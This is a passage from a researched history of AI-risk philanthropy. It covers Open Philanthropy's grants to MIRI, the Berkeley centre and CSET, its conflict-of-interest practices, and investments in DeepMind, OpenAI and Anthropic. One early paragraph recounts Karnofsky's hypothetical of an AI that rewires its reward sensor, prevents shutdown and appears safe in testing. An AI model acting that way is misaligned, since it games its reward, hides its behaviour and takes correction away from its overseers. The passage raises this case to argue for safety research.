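The staff had begun investigating what mainstream computer scientists thought of the arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They paused this work when they heard that FLI was planning its Puerto Rico conference, and sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt to attend. The open letter that followed persuaded them that a wide variety of experts took the risks seriously. But Musk's $10 million pledge meant there might be less for another funder to do.

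In March 2015, Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first among global catastrophic risks and put AI in the next group, alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. By September AI had moved up, and GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) listed investigating it further among the top priorities, possibly with a full-time hire.

Karnofsky made the full argument in May 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which took the three criteria in turn. Under importance, he considered "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was moderately confident that the chance of it arriving within 20 years was at least 10 per cent, and much more confident that it was at least 1 per cent.

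Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm. His main worries were that terrorists or authoritarian governments would misuse it, and that a powerful system would cause a catastrophe by accident. He illustrated the second with reinforcement learning, a technique in which software learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward. A system that gets its reward from the score in a video game can learn to play very well. A far more capable system with access to the outside world could instead alter the sensor that reports its reward so that it always showed the maximum, and then stop anyone from switching the system off or changing the sensor back. The system might look safe in testing because it had not yet learned enough about the world to do this.

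He thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely, but he believed the stakes more than made up for the low probability because they were so much higher than in any American policy issue Open Philanthropy had studied.

AI risk was also neglected. Many people worked on AI, but few worked on its dangers, and the organisations that did had little contact with mainstream researchers. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder as large as Musk, who had by then turned most of his attention to OpenAI.

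Karnofsky's biggest doubt had been whether the work was tractable. He used to think AI methods would change so much before anyone built transformative AI that early safety research would be useless. He found this objection much weaker once he took seriously the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. Researchers had also told him about technical problems that people could already work on. Even if the research produced nothing useful, he thought funding it would increase the number of capable people who had thought about the risks. This makes the case for the programme hard to test, because a grant could count as worthwhile without producing a useful result.

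To find people who disagreed, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers to talk and had spoken to 25 of them when Karnofsky wrote. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers it suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards agreement. Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations, because his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community already shared his view.

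At first, Open Philanthropy mainly committed staff time to AI risk. Its *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* forecast at least $10 million each for criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. For AI, Karnofsky promised more senior staff time than for any other cause, because he saw few good grants ready to be made.

Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that his forecast of a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 had felt very bold in 2016 but now looked accurate or even conservative. That supports his judgement of how soon the problem might become urgent, but it does not show whether the grants have made a catastrophe less likely, which is much harder to judge.

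### How the staff decided on $500,000 for MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and published an unusually frank explanation of the grant. MIRI was doing highly theoretical research on how to design reliable reasoning systems, and few people outside its circle were qualified to judge it.

The staff asked MIRI for its five best results from the previous 18 months. Four of these concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the four written papers so that two advisers read each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research himself. The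 staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

Reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The staff compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for reducing the risk, and thought it especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work. If MIRI was right, the reviews were weak evidence, but the staff saw no compelling alternative.

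Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, decided with Dewey and Karnofsky how much to give MIRI. They thought any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible. They rejected the largest sum, which over two years would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, because they had doubts about the research. They still wanted to give something, partly because those doubts might be mistaken and partly because MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI the right values since 2001, when hardly anyone else was. They also felt they owed MIRI something for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. They chose a sum that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI".

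Open Philanthropy's staff had planned a deeper reassessment after two years, but raised MIRI's grant after one. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier annual rate. An outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", the one result that no outside reviewer had seen in 2016. That review had a large effect, since the staff's other advisers still left them sceptical on balance. The staff also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI because they had by then made several other AI grants.

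Open Philanthropy's published explanations of its grants to MIRI soon became much shorter. For a 2019 grant of $2,652,500, it referred readers to its earlier arguments and said that a committee on support for effective altruism had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The same committee set the size of the 2020 grant, which MIRI (2020) announced as $7,703,750 over two years, its largest to date. Together with the remaining 2019 money, this grant would cover about 60 per cent of MIRI's predicted budget.

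Some of this money came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, rather than from Facebook. He supplied $1.46 million of the 2020 grant through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Including his share, the four grants total $14,606,250, very close to the $14,758,050 that MIRI's contributor list credited to Open Philanthropy in 2021. About a tenth of the amount credited to Open Philanthropy therefore seems to have come from Delo.

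### The Berkeley centre and the Georgetown think tank

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | General support |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Launch, over five years |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | General support, over three years |
| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55,000,000 | Launch, over five years |
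| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | General support, over two years |
| November 2019 | Berkeley centre | $200,000 | Graduate students and postdocs |
| February 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | General support, over two years |
| January 2021 | Berkeley centre | $11,955,246 | Renewal, over five years |
| January 2021 | Georgetown centre | $8,000,000 | General support |
| August 2021 | Georgetown centre | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years |
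| | **Total** | **$134,237,046** | |

The table leaves out smaller recipients, the 2015 contribution to FLI's competition and a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Many of the grants ran for several years, so recipients had not yet received all of this money when FTX collapsed.

Stuart Russell, who led the Berkeley centre, co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. In Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, the staff wrote that they knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on the risks. They hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of computer science and let researchers build careers in it. Russell did not plan to open the centre without substantial new money, and the staff knew of no one else likely to provide it soon. So that they could check their judgement later, they recorded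 a forecast of a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their advisers.

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* lists a small supplement, and its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists a renewal more than twice the size of the original grant. The foundation revised the renewal amount in April 2024, so the figure in the table may differ from what it promised in 2021.

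The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $101.9 million of the total, about three-quarters. It advises policymakers on technology and national security, and Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* described it as the biggest American centre of its kind. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argued that national security officials were often too concerned with technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can encourage an arms race. Open Philanthropy's staff wanted those officials to have better advice before demands for government action on AI became frequent. They also admitted that the grant might be premature and that drawing attention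 to AI and security could lead to harmful regulation.

Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant, later wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) that so much money went to research, advice and training because the staff often did not know whether achieving a particular policy goal would be good or bad. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, for example, or it might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

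This kind of uncertainty can greatly reduce the value of a grant. In Muehlhauser's example, a $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected benefit of 40 units. If it also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units and the cost per unit rises from $25,000 to $50,000. Better information and more experts seemed useful in more of the possible outcomes.

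Muehlhauser was willing to fund people with no interest in transformative AI if their work might still improve how it turned out. The CSET grants therefore count as AI risk funding because of the funder's motive, though much of the work they paid for concerned more ordinary questions of security policy.

### AI beside global health and other causes

AI was a modest part of the couple's giving for most of this period. By 2018, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they had given about $225 million through GiveWell, mostly to charities that help the world's poorest people. Open Philanthropy had given about $56 million to scientific research since 2016, $47 million to farm animal welfare since late 2015, and $51 million to AI safety, including $30 million to OpenAI.

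GiveWell and its charities received $90 million in 2017, about 37 per cent of the year's giving. In January 2018 Karnofsky wrote that their share would probably fall to about 10 per cent, and that more than half of all available capital was reasonably likely to go to improving civilisation's long-term prospects. He expected the sum for global health to stay roughly constant, so annual giving would have to reach about $900 million for $90 million to become a tenth of the total.

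The shift toward AI was slow. When Open Philanthropy announced its first CSET grant, of $55 million, in January 2019, it noted that even with the grant included, it still spent less per year on AI than on global health or scientific research. Years later, after Moskovitz and Tuna had given away more than $4 billion, global health was still their largest category, according to the summary of a Forbes article on Good Ventures' *In the News* page.

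### How far Moskovitz and Tuna relied on their staff

Moskovitz and Tuna sat on Open Philanthropy's board with Karnofsky, Berger and Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell. Tuna helped choose the causes, but programme officers did not have to convince the board of every grant. The Stanford Social Innovation Review described a "50-40-10 rule". An officer with $10 million to give had to persuade the board that about $5 million of it was going to good ideas. For another $4 million, Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger only had to see why the grants made sense, even if they did not entirely agree. The last $1 million got quick approval unless something looked wrong.

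Tuna has since confirmed that she deferred to others on AI. She told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy, her heart was in global health and development. She approved of the AI safety programme but admitted that she had not shared her colleagues' sense of urgency. She came to share it as AI progress accelerated and because she trusted the people closest to the work. She gave the interview about a decade after the first AI grants and may remember events as neater than they were, but she would be unlikely to admit that she had lacked conviction if she wanted credit for foresight.

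Muehlhauser described the AI programme as part of a portfolio motivated by longtermism, but Tuna's support for it mainly shows that she trusted her staff's judgement.

### Friends, housemates and former colleagues

The people making these grants often knew the people receiving them. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI before he helped review its research, and the staff asked MIRI to favour work by its newer researchers partly to avoid a conflict of interest. Muehlhauser had been MIRI's executive director, according to *Luke Muehlhauser*, an Alignment Forum entry by Natália, Crowley and David_Kristoffersson. CSET's founding team included Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy.

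For a time Open Philanthropy published such ties. With the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, were by then researchers at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says some had unnecessarily infringed the privacy of staff and grantees. Grant investigators still had to declare relevant relationships internally before anyone approved a grant. The policy also defends funding acquaintances, on the grounds that a ban would rule out some of the best opportunities.

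According to Open Philanthropy's later summary of its conflict-of-interest rules, investigators list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and similar ties, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team identifies serious conflicts and decides how to handle them. It may require the investigator to disclose the conflict to the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the case.

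These safeguards are sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether they worked. More than nine-tenths of the money in the table above was granted after August 2017. Readers can examine the published reasons for those grants but usually cannot tell who knew whom.

### The complaint that one funder set the agenda

A foundation that looks for neglected causes will often become the largest funder of whatever it chooses. The Stanford Social Innovation Review warned in 2018 that misjudgements or abuse of such power could seriously damage a cause. Its main example was farm animal welfare, where $47 million from Open Philanthropy had steered the movement towards campaigns for better conditions for chickens and fish, and away from promoting veganism or running sanctuaries.

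AI risk research was open to the same influence. Open Philanthropy had planned to provide about half of MIRI's budget and ended up providing more. It also paid for the launch of the Berkeley centre and CSET. Its staff were aware of the problem. When Open Philanthropy explained the OpenAI grant, it wrote that it often hesitated to provide too much of an organisation's funding, and that it was less comfortable with its share at other AI grantees. It also chose $500,000 for MIRI as a signal of its attitude, which assumed that other people would treat the size of its grants as a judgement of the recipients.

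Another critic, Jon Behar, who had worked with Karnofsky at Bridgewater, told the magazine that effective altruism's leaders were disproportionately young, lacked humility and heard too few other perspectives. William Schambra of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected to the whole method and told O'Neil that calculating how many future lives a grant might save was "a total crock".

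Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy had many projects that questioned its own basic assumptions. He pointed to its study of cage-free farming, begun after activists argued that cage-free housing might not improve hens' lives. A staff member spent the equivalent of six weeks on a 9,500-word review. She concluded that the cage-free campaigns had done more good than harm, but that Open Philanthropy should have examined the evidence more thoroughly before funding them.

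On AI, Berger and Oehlsen answered that the foundation had deliberately given grantees freedom and had funded many who disagreed about the risks and how to reduce them. They called this "a feature of our approach, not a bug". They also mentioned an essay contest on AI risk whose top prize went to a paper that strongly challenged the foundation's thinking.

The MIRI grants support this defence, since the staff repeatedly funded research they doubted. But the defence only partly answers the complaint, because grantees could disagree with the foundation and with each other but still needed its staff's approval to get funding. Researchers with few other places to apply had a reason to choose projects the staff would like.

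Because the field depended on one funder, Open Philanthropy, it was also exposed to that funder's practical limits. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical AI safety grants there, later conceded that a shortage of grantmakers had held back the programme for a year or two, though he had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), Muehlhauser reminded effective altruists that Open Philanthropy had limited funds, staff and knowledge and could not do everything.

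### Where the couple's giving stands in 2026

Moskovitz and Tuna have given away more than $5 billion. He stepped down as Asana's chief executive in 2025, and she chairs Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that year. Berger runs it, and Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*.

Tuna is proud of the early AI grants but credits colleagues "who saw a massive, neglected opportunity". She says she regrets that the staff, who identified lead poisoning as a possible cause area in 2019, were slow to fund work on it while they waited for more research. She now feels the urgency of AI safety herself and says she cares no less about global health. Coefficient also depends less on the couple than it used to, and in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from other donors.

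## Investing in AI companies for the sake of safety

The institutes that early donors and Open Philanthropy supported mostly studied AI risk from outside the companies building advanced AI. Between 2010 and 2022, several of the same donors also helped finance DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of them hoped their money would let them make the companies more careful.

### The case for buying influence

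Tallinn said on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, that he invests in AI companies to "have a voice in a company and displace investors that do not care".

Having a voice means that founders take an investor's calls, and sometimes that the investor can question their plans as a director. Displacement depends on whether others would have provided the money anyway. Suppose a company wants to raise $100 million and has plenty of willing investors. If Tallinn supplies $10 million, the company still raises $100 million, but a tenth of it now comes from someone who worries about safety. If the company could have found only $90 million without him, his money displaces nobody and lets the company train larger models sooner, which he wants to prevent. Tallinn told Hsu that his main constraint was "to not accelerate those companies", and that he was therefore always a small investor.

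It is hard for an investor to influence an AI company without also speeding it up. Founders have most reason to listen to an investor whose money they could not easily replace, and that money is also the most likely to accelerate the company's work.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) made a different argument, which applied to donations as well as investments. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a leading AI company would probably have "far more influence over how things play out" than an organisation that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy thought such companies could make safety research respectable and offer careers to people who wanted to do it. It also found planning ten or more years ahead very hard, and expected a close relationship with one company to prepare it for many possible futures. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the only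 clearly suitable companies.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and met Thiel that year through the Singularity Summit. Hassabis later called him the company's first "major" investor. Thiel had never invested outside the United States and wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, but the founders persuaded him to let it stay.

Thiel invested in DeepMind through his venture firm, Founders Fund. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $600 million. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* worked out who owned the company at the time from its annual return. The percentages and values below are based on the share counts in that return and exclude any stock options.

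| Shareholder | Shares | Share of company | Value at $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $164 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $126 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $32 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $27 million |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $18 million |

Founders Fund owned more than any one founder, but the three founders together owned 30.7 per cent, so the article's headline is true only if the founders are counted separately.

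Tallinn was not one of DeepMind's original backers, though people often name him as one alongside Thiel. By his own account, he took no part in the first round, and his investment fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. At the reported price, that stake was worth roughly $6 million.

Both investors had some formal influence. The official register's *Company Overview for DeepMind Technologies Limited* confirms that Luke Nosek of Founders Fund was a director. Tallinn, who held only a 1 per cent stake, also served as an "investor director", according to his speaker biography for *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020*. But a DeepMind spokesperson told the press that the founders always held a majority on the board, so the investors could argue with them but not outvote them. There is no public evidence that either director changed a decision for the sake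 of safety. The old shareholders lost their votes once Google owned the company.

Of the two, only Tallinn clearly invested out of concern about AI risk. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that he was sceptical about the risk until March 2009, when he talked to Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. Thiel wanted faster technological progress, and safety does not seem to have affected when he bought or stopped buying. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says he was comfortable investing in the company in 2010 partly because almost nobody else would have. By late 2012 he thought it was too expensive and too mainstream, and he invested no more.

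DeepMind then ran short of money, which helped push its founders to sell to Google. This raises a doubt about Tallinn's rule of keeping his investments small. If investors worried about AI risk had bought more of DeepMind, it might have grown faster, but it might also have stayed independent, with their directors on its board.

### Musk's pledge to OpenAI and what he paid

By 2015 Google owned the leading AI laboratory. Musk told a jury in 2026 that he had wanted OpenAI to be a nonprofit because he was worried about safety and did not want only companies like Google to control the technology.

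Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, at first planned to raise $100 million. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) quotes Musk's objection that that amount would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing a commitment of $1 billion and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

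According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), Musk testified in April 2026 that he had given OpenAI $38 million, after its lawyer had asked him several times whether he had contributed anywhere near $1 billion. He said he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. A courtroom report, *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), adds that he made his last quarterly payment of $5 million in May 2017 and kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020. In 2023 he had put his donations at about $100 million, which was evidently wrong.

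The two sides still disagree about how much of OpenAI's early money this was. Musk contends that it was roughly 60 per cent, according to China Daily (2026), which would put the total at about $63 million. Fortune reported OpenAI's figures as under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else, which would make his share at most a third. Both could be right if Musk is counting a shorter period. Most of his money went through donor-advised funds, according to The Republic, so outsiders could not have worked out the sum before the lawsuit.

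### Musk's attempt to control OpenAI

Musk's support made him co-chair of OpenAI with Altman. In 2017 he tried to gain much more control. The founders had realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they agreed with Musk that OpenAI should have a for-profit arm. They then spent about six weeks negotiating over who would run it.

OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails while Musk was suing it. It chose ones that helped its case, but Musk's testimony confirmed the main terms. He would have held a majority of the shares at first and appointed four members of a board of about 12. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, would have had one seat each. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". If the board grew to 16, he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called the least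 he was comfortable with.

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him of his fear that Hassabis could create an AI dictatorship and said it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could do the same. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. He had made his last quarterly payment four months earlier. In early 2018 he proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI's staff refused, and he left the board that February.

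Buying influence for the sake of safety assumes that the investor will use power more safely than the people who already have it, and this quarrel exposes that assumption. Musk believed it of himself, but Brockman and Sutskever thought no single person should have so much control, however worried about AI. In the published emails, they argue almost entirely about who would be in charge and how to keep up with Google, and Musk does not ask for a safety measure in return for his money. His only effective power was to stop funding OpenAI, which then had to look for money elsewhere. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company and took investment from Microsoft.

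Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had broken a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. After a three-week trial, an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had filed too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never ruled on whether the founders had made such a promise and broken it. But *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* reports that Musk had agreed to the creation of a for-profit company and decided not to invest in it after he failed to win control.

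### Open Philanthropy's $30 million and Karnofsky's board seat

In March 2017, a few months before Musk's negotiations broke down, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy received no shares. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee safety and governance work.

OpenAI had asked only about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy answered with this larger proposal. Its staff thought unrestricted money would probably do some good by itself, but they wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

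OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had not always agreed about safety. OpenAI initially believed that AI should be spread as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might be right, but that some breakthroughs might prove too dangerous to share. OpenAI had since written that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

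Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, offered a less flattering explanation of the deal. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If the sum was still too small to matter much to OpenAI, he argued, then OpenAI must have wanted a respected safety funder's approval in exchange for the board seat.

His suspicion about approval is plausible, but the money mattered more than he assumed. By OpenAI's own figures, $30 million was roughly a fifth of all the donations it raised as a nonprofit. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that expanding from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, would cost at most $17 million to $18 million over the following year. Open Philanthropy's annual payment would have covered more than half of that.

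It is much harder to find out what Karnofsky did with the seat. When asked on the EA Forum, Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, was unsure what he could share for legal reasons. He said in general terms that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is difficult to show what any one director changed. During Karnofsky's term, OpenAI created its for-profit arm, made its deal with Microsoft and built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. Karnofsky evidently did not stop these things, and may not have wanted to, but he may have improved how OpenAI did them.

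Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, became a director the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. They had the legal power to remove him, but employees and investors revolted. Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

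### Anthropic's first two rounds

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the group did so partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. People worried about AI risk led Anthropic's first two funding rounds.

| Round | Amount | Led by | Other investors named |
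|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt |
| Series B, April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | Caroline Ellison, James McClave, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research |

Anthropic (2021) named Moskovitz, rather than Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures, as an investor in the first round. The company's announcement of the second round does not list him. Three of the six investors it lists came from FTX and Alameda Research: Bankman-Fried, who had founded both companies; Ellison, who ran Alameda; and Singh, a senior engineer at FTX.

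Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. He thought it was great that the new company would focus on safety, but told Semafor that "this is proliferation", since one more competitor could make the others hurry. As lead investor, Tallinn could have taken a board seat, but he argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he considered a good representative of his worries. Muehlhauser joined the board.

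In March 2023 FLI, which Tallinn had co-founded, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their most advanced experiments for six months. Anthropic did not sign. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the company does not sign petitions as a matter of policy. Hsu asked Tallinn whether he ever went to Anthropic's offices and told Amodei to stop. Tallinn said he did not try "because that wouldn't work".

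He credited the company with waiting to release its chatbot, Claude, while it dealt with safety concerns, and he called it the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen. But the founders already had those concerns when they left OpenAI, so they might well have waited without him, and an investor who picks a careful company cannot easily tell whether his money made it careful.

Open Philanthropy had obtained a seat on OpenAI's board for $30 million. Bankman-Fried's companies supplied far more money to Anthropic, about $500 million of its second round, but he received less power. He did not join the board, and his shares carried no votes.

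The Anthropic shares did extremely well as investments. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its stake early, in 2024, for about $1.3 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic announced a funding round that valued the company at $183 billion, so early investors who had kept their shares held $1.83 billion for each 1 per cent of the company they owned.

### Did the money speed up the race?

Critics think that these investors helped to create the danger they feared. With more money, a company can buy more chips and hire more researchers, so it makes faster progress and its rivals hurry to catch up. New companies intensify this race. Musk owned shares in DeepMind, came to fear Google's control of it, and helped to start OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's researchers lost confidence in its approach to safety and started Anthropic. Musk also lost confidence in OpenAI and started xAI in 2023. By then four laboratories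 were competing, and each of the three newer ones had a founder who distrusted the existing ones.

The people safety funders trusted were also among the fastest at improving AI. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* points out that Dario Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. Before that, he helped Open Philanthropy choose which safety research to fund.

Moskovitz has replied to this objection in the case of OpenAI. OpenAI was more than a year old when it got the grant, and he thought it would almost certainly have started anyway. He thought that without the $30 million it would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019. "My hope is we actually slowed acceleration by participating," Moskovitz wrote, though he was more confident that the grant had not added to acceleration. He also rejected the idea that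 OpenAI had given up a board seat because it was desperate for the money. He remembered Altman welcoming Open Philanthropy to join but not minding if it preferred not to.

One critic answered him by comparing expensive experiments to draws from an imaginary urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough that will attract large investors. How much an extra $30 million helps then depends on how much the company already has. With $1 billion, it can make 1,000 draws and is almost certain to succeed anyway. With $100 million, its chance of at least one success is 63 per cent, and another 30 draws raise this to 73 per cent.

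Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, and had seen it raise money several times with a good story and modest technical milestones. He also noted that OpenAI's original donors had promised up to $1 billion, which it should in theory have been able to draw on.

The trial has since weakened this last point. Musk had promised to cover any shortfall, but he made his last quarterly payment two months after Open Philanthropy awarded its grant, and OpenAI's donations never came close to $1 billion. OpenAI was much closer to the poorer company in the example, so the grant probably let it do more research in 2017 and 2018 than it could otherwise have afforded. Moskovitz may still be right about the overall effect, because without the grant OpenAI might have turned to commercial investors a year earlier and grown faster afterward. Nobody can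 know what would have happened, and he has an obvious reason to prefer his version.

Tallinn defends his investments by saying that he displaces other investors and keeps his stakes small. This defence works well for DeepMind, where he owned about 1 per cent and joined only after others had financed the company. It fits Anthropic less well, because he led its first round of $124 million. The company never published how much of that money was his, but a lead investor normally helps to set the terms and gives others the confidence to join.

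The second round is the least likely to have displaced money from other investors. Anthropic had about 40 employees when it raised $580 million, more than four times what Open Philanthropy had granted to MIRI and the Berkeley and Georgetown centres combined. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and few investors would have put half a billion dollars into a small research company with no product, so most of the money probably would not have come from elsewhere.

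Anthropic said it would use the money to build large-scale infrastructure for studying and improving the safety of models that take a great deal of computing power to train. Some problems appear only in large models, but a company that trains such models to study them can also sell them. Tallinn has come to see safety research as "a double-edged sword", because people who understand a system better can also make it cheaper or more capable.

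By 2023 he had invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, many of them outside the leading group of AI companies. He told Semafor that this strategy, "Plan A," had failed. He complained that people at the laboratories were worried in private but avoided taking public steps to address the problem. He now wanted governments to limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a new model, a rule that would apply to Anthropic as well as its rivals.

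## Elon Musk's praise of longtermist books and what it was worth

Musk gave publicity as well as money to the philosophers who warned about AI, though neither the money nor his public statements committed him to longtermism. On 3 August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and said that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Pasick reported in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014). He also hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a larger one. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*, he also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* and wanted governments to start regulating AI.

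Musk attended two conferences in 2015. The first, held in Puerto Rico in January, was about AI safety. It was not an effective altruism event, though Bostrom and Toby Ord appear with Musk on the Future of Life Institute's list of participants. The second was EA Global, an effective altruism conference held at Google later that year. The New York Times' *How a Scottish Moral Philosopher Got Elon Musk's Number* confirms that Musk spoke there on a panel about the risks of AI. He met MacAskill at an effective altruism conference that year but never officially joined the movement.

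Musk endorsed longtermism itself only in 2022. That year he shared a link to Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" and called it "likely the most important paper ever written", according to Deccan Herald's *The techno-futuristic philosophy behind Elon Musk's mania*. Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in colonising our supercluster of galaxies loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. He still put safety ahead of faster colonisation, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades therefore wastes a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction would waste all of it.

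On 2 August 2022, Musk shared MacAskill's announcement of *What We Owe the Future* with his 108 million followers, writing, "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." The book came out two weeks later. MacAskill replied with a long thread on where he agreed and disagreed with Musk.

### What MacAskill argues and where Musk differs

MacAskill starts from the premise that future people count. He calculates that if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species and the population stays at its present size, 80 trillion people are still to come, or ten thousand for everyone alive today. The present generation can help them by making sure civilisation survives and by improving the values it passes on.

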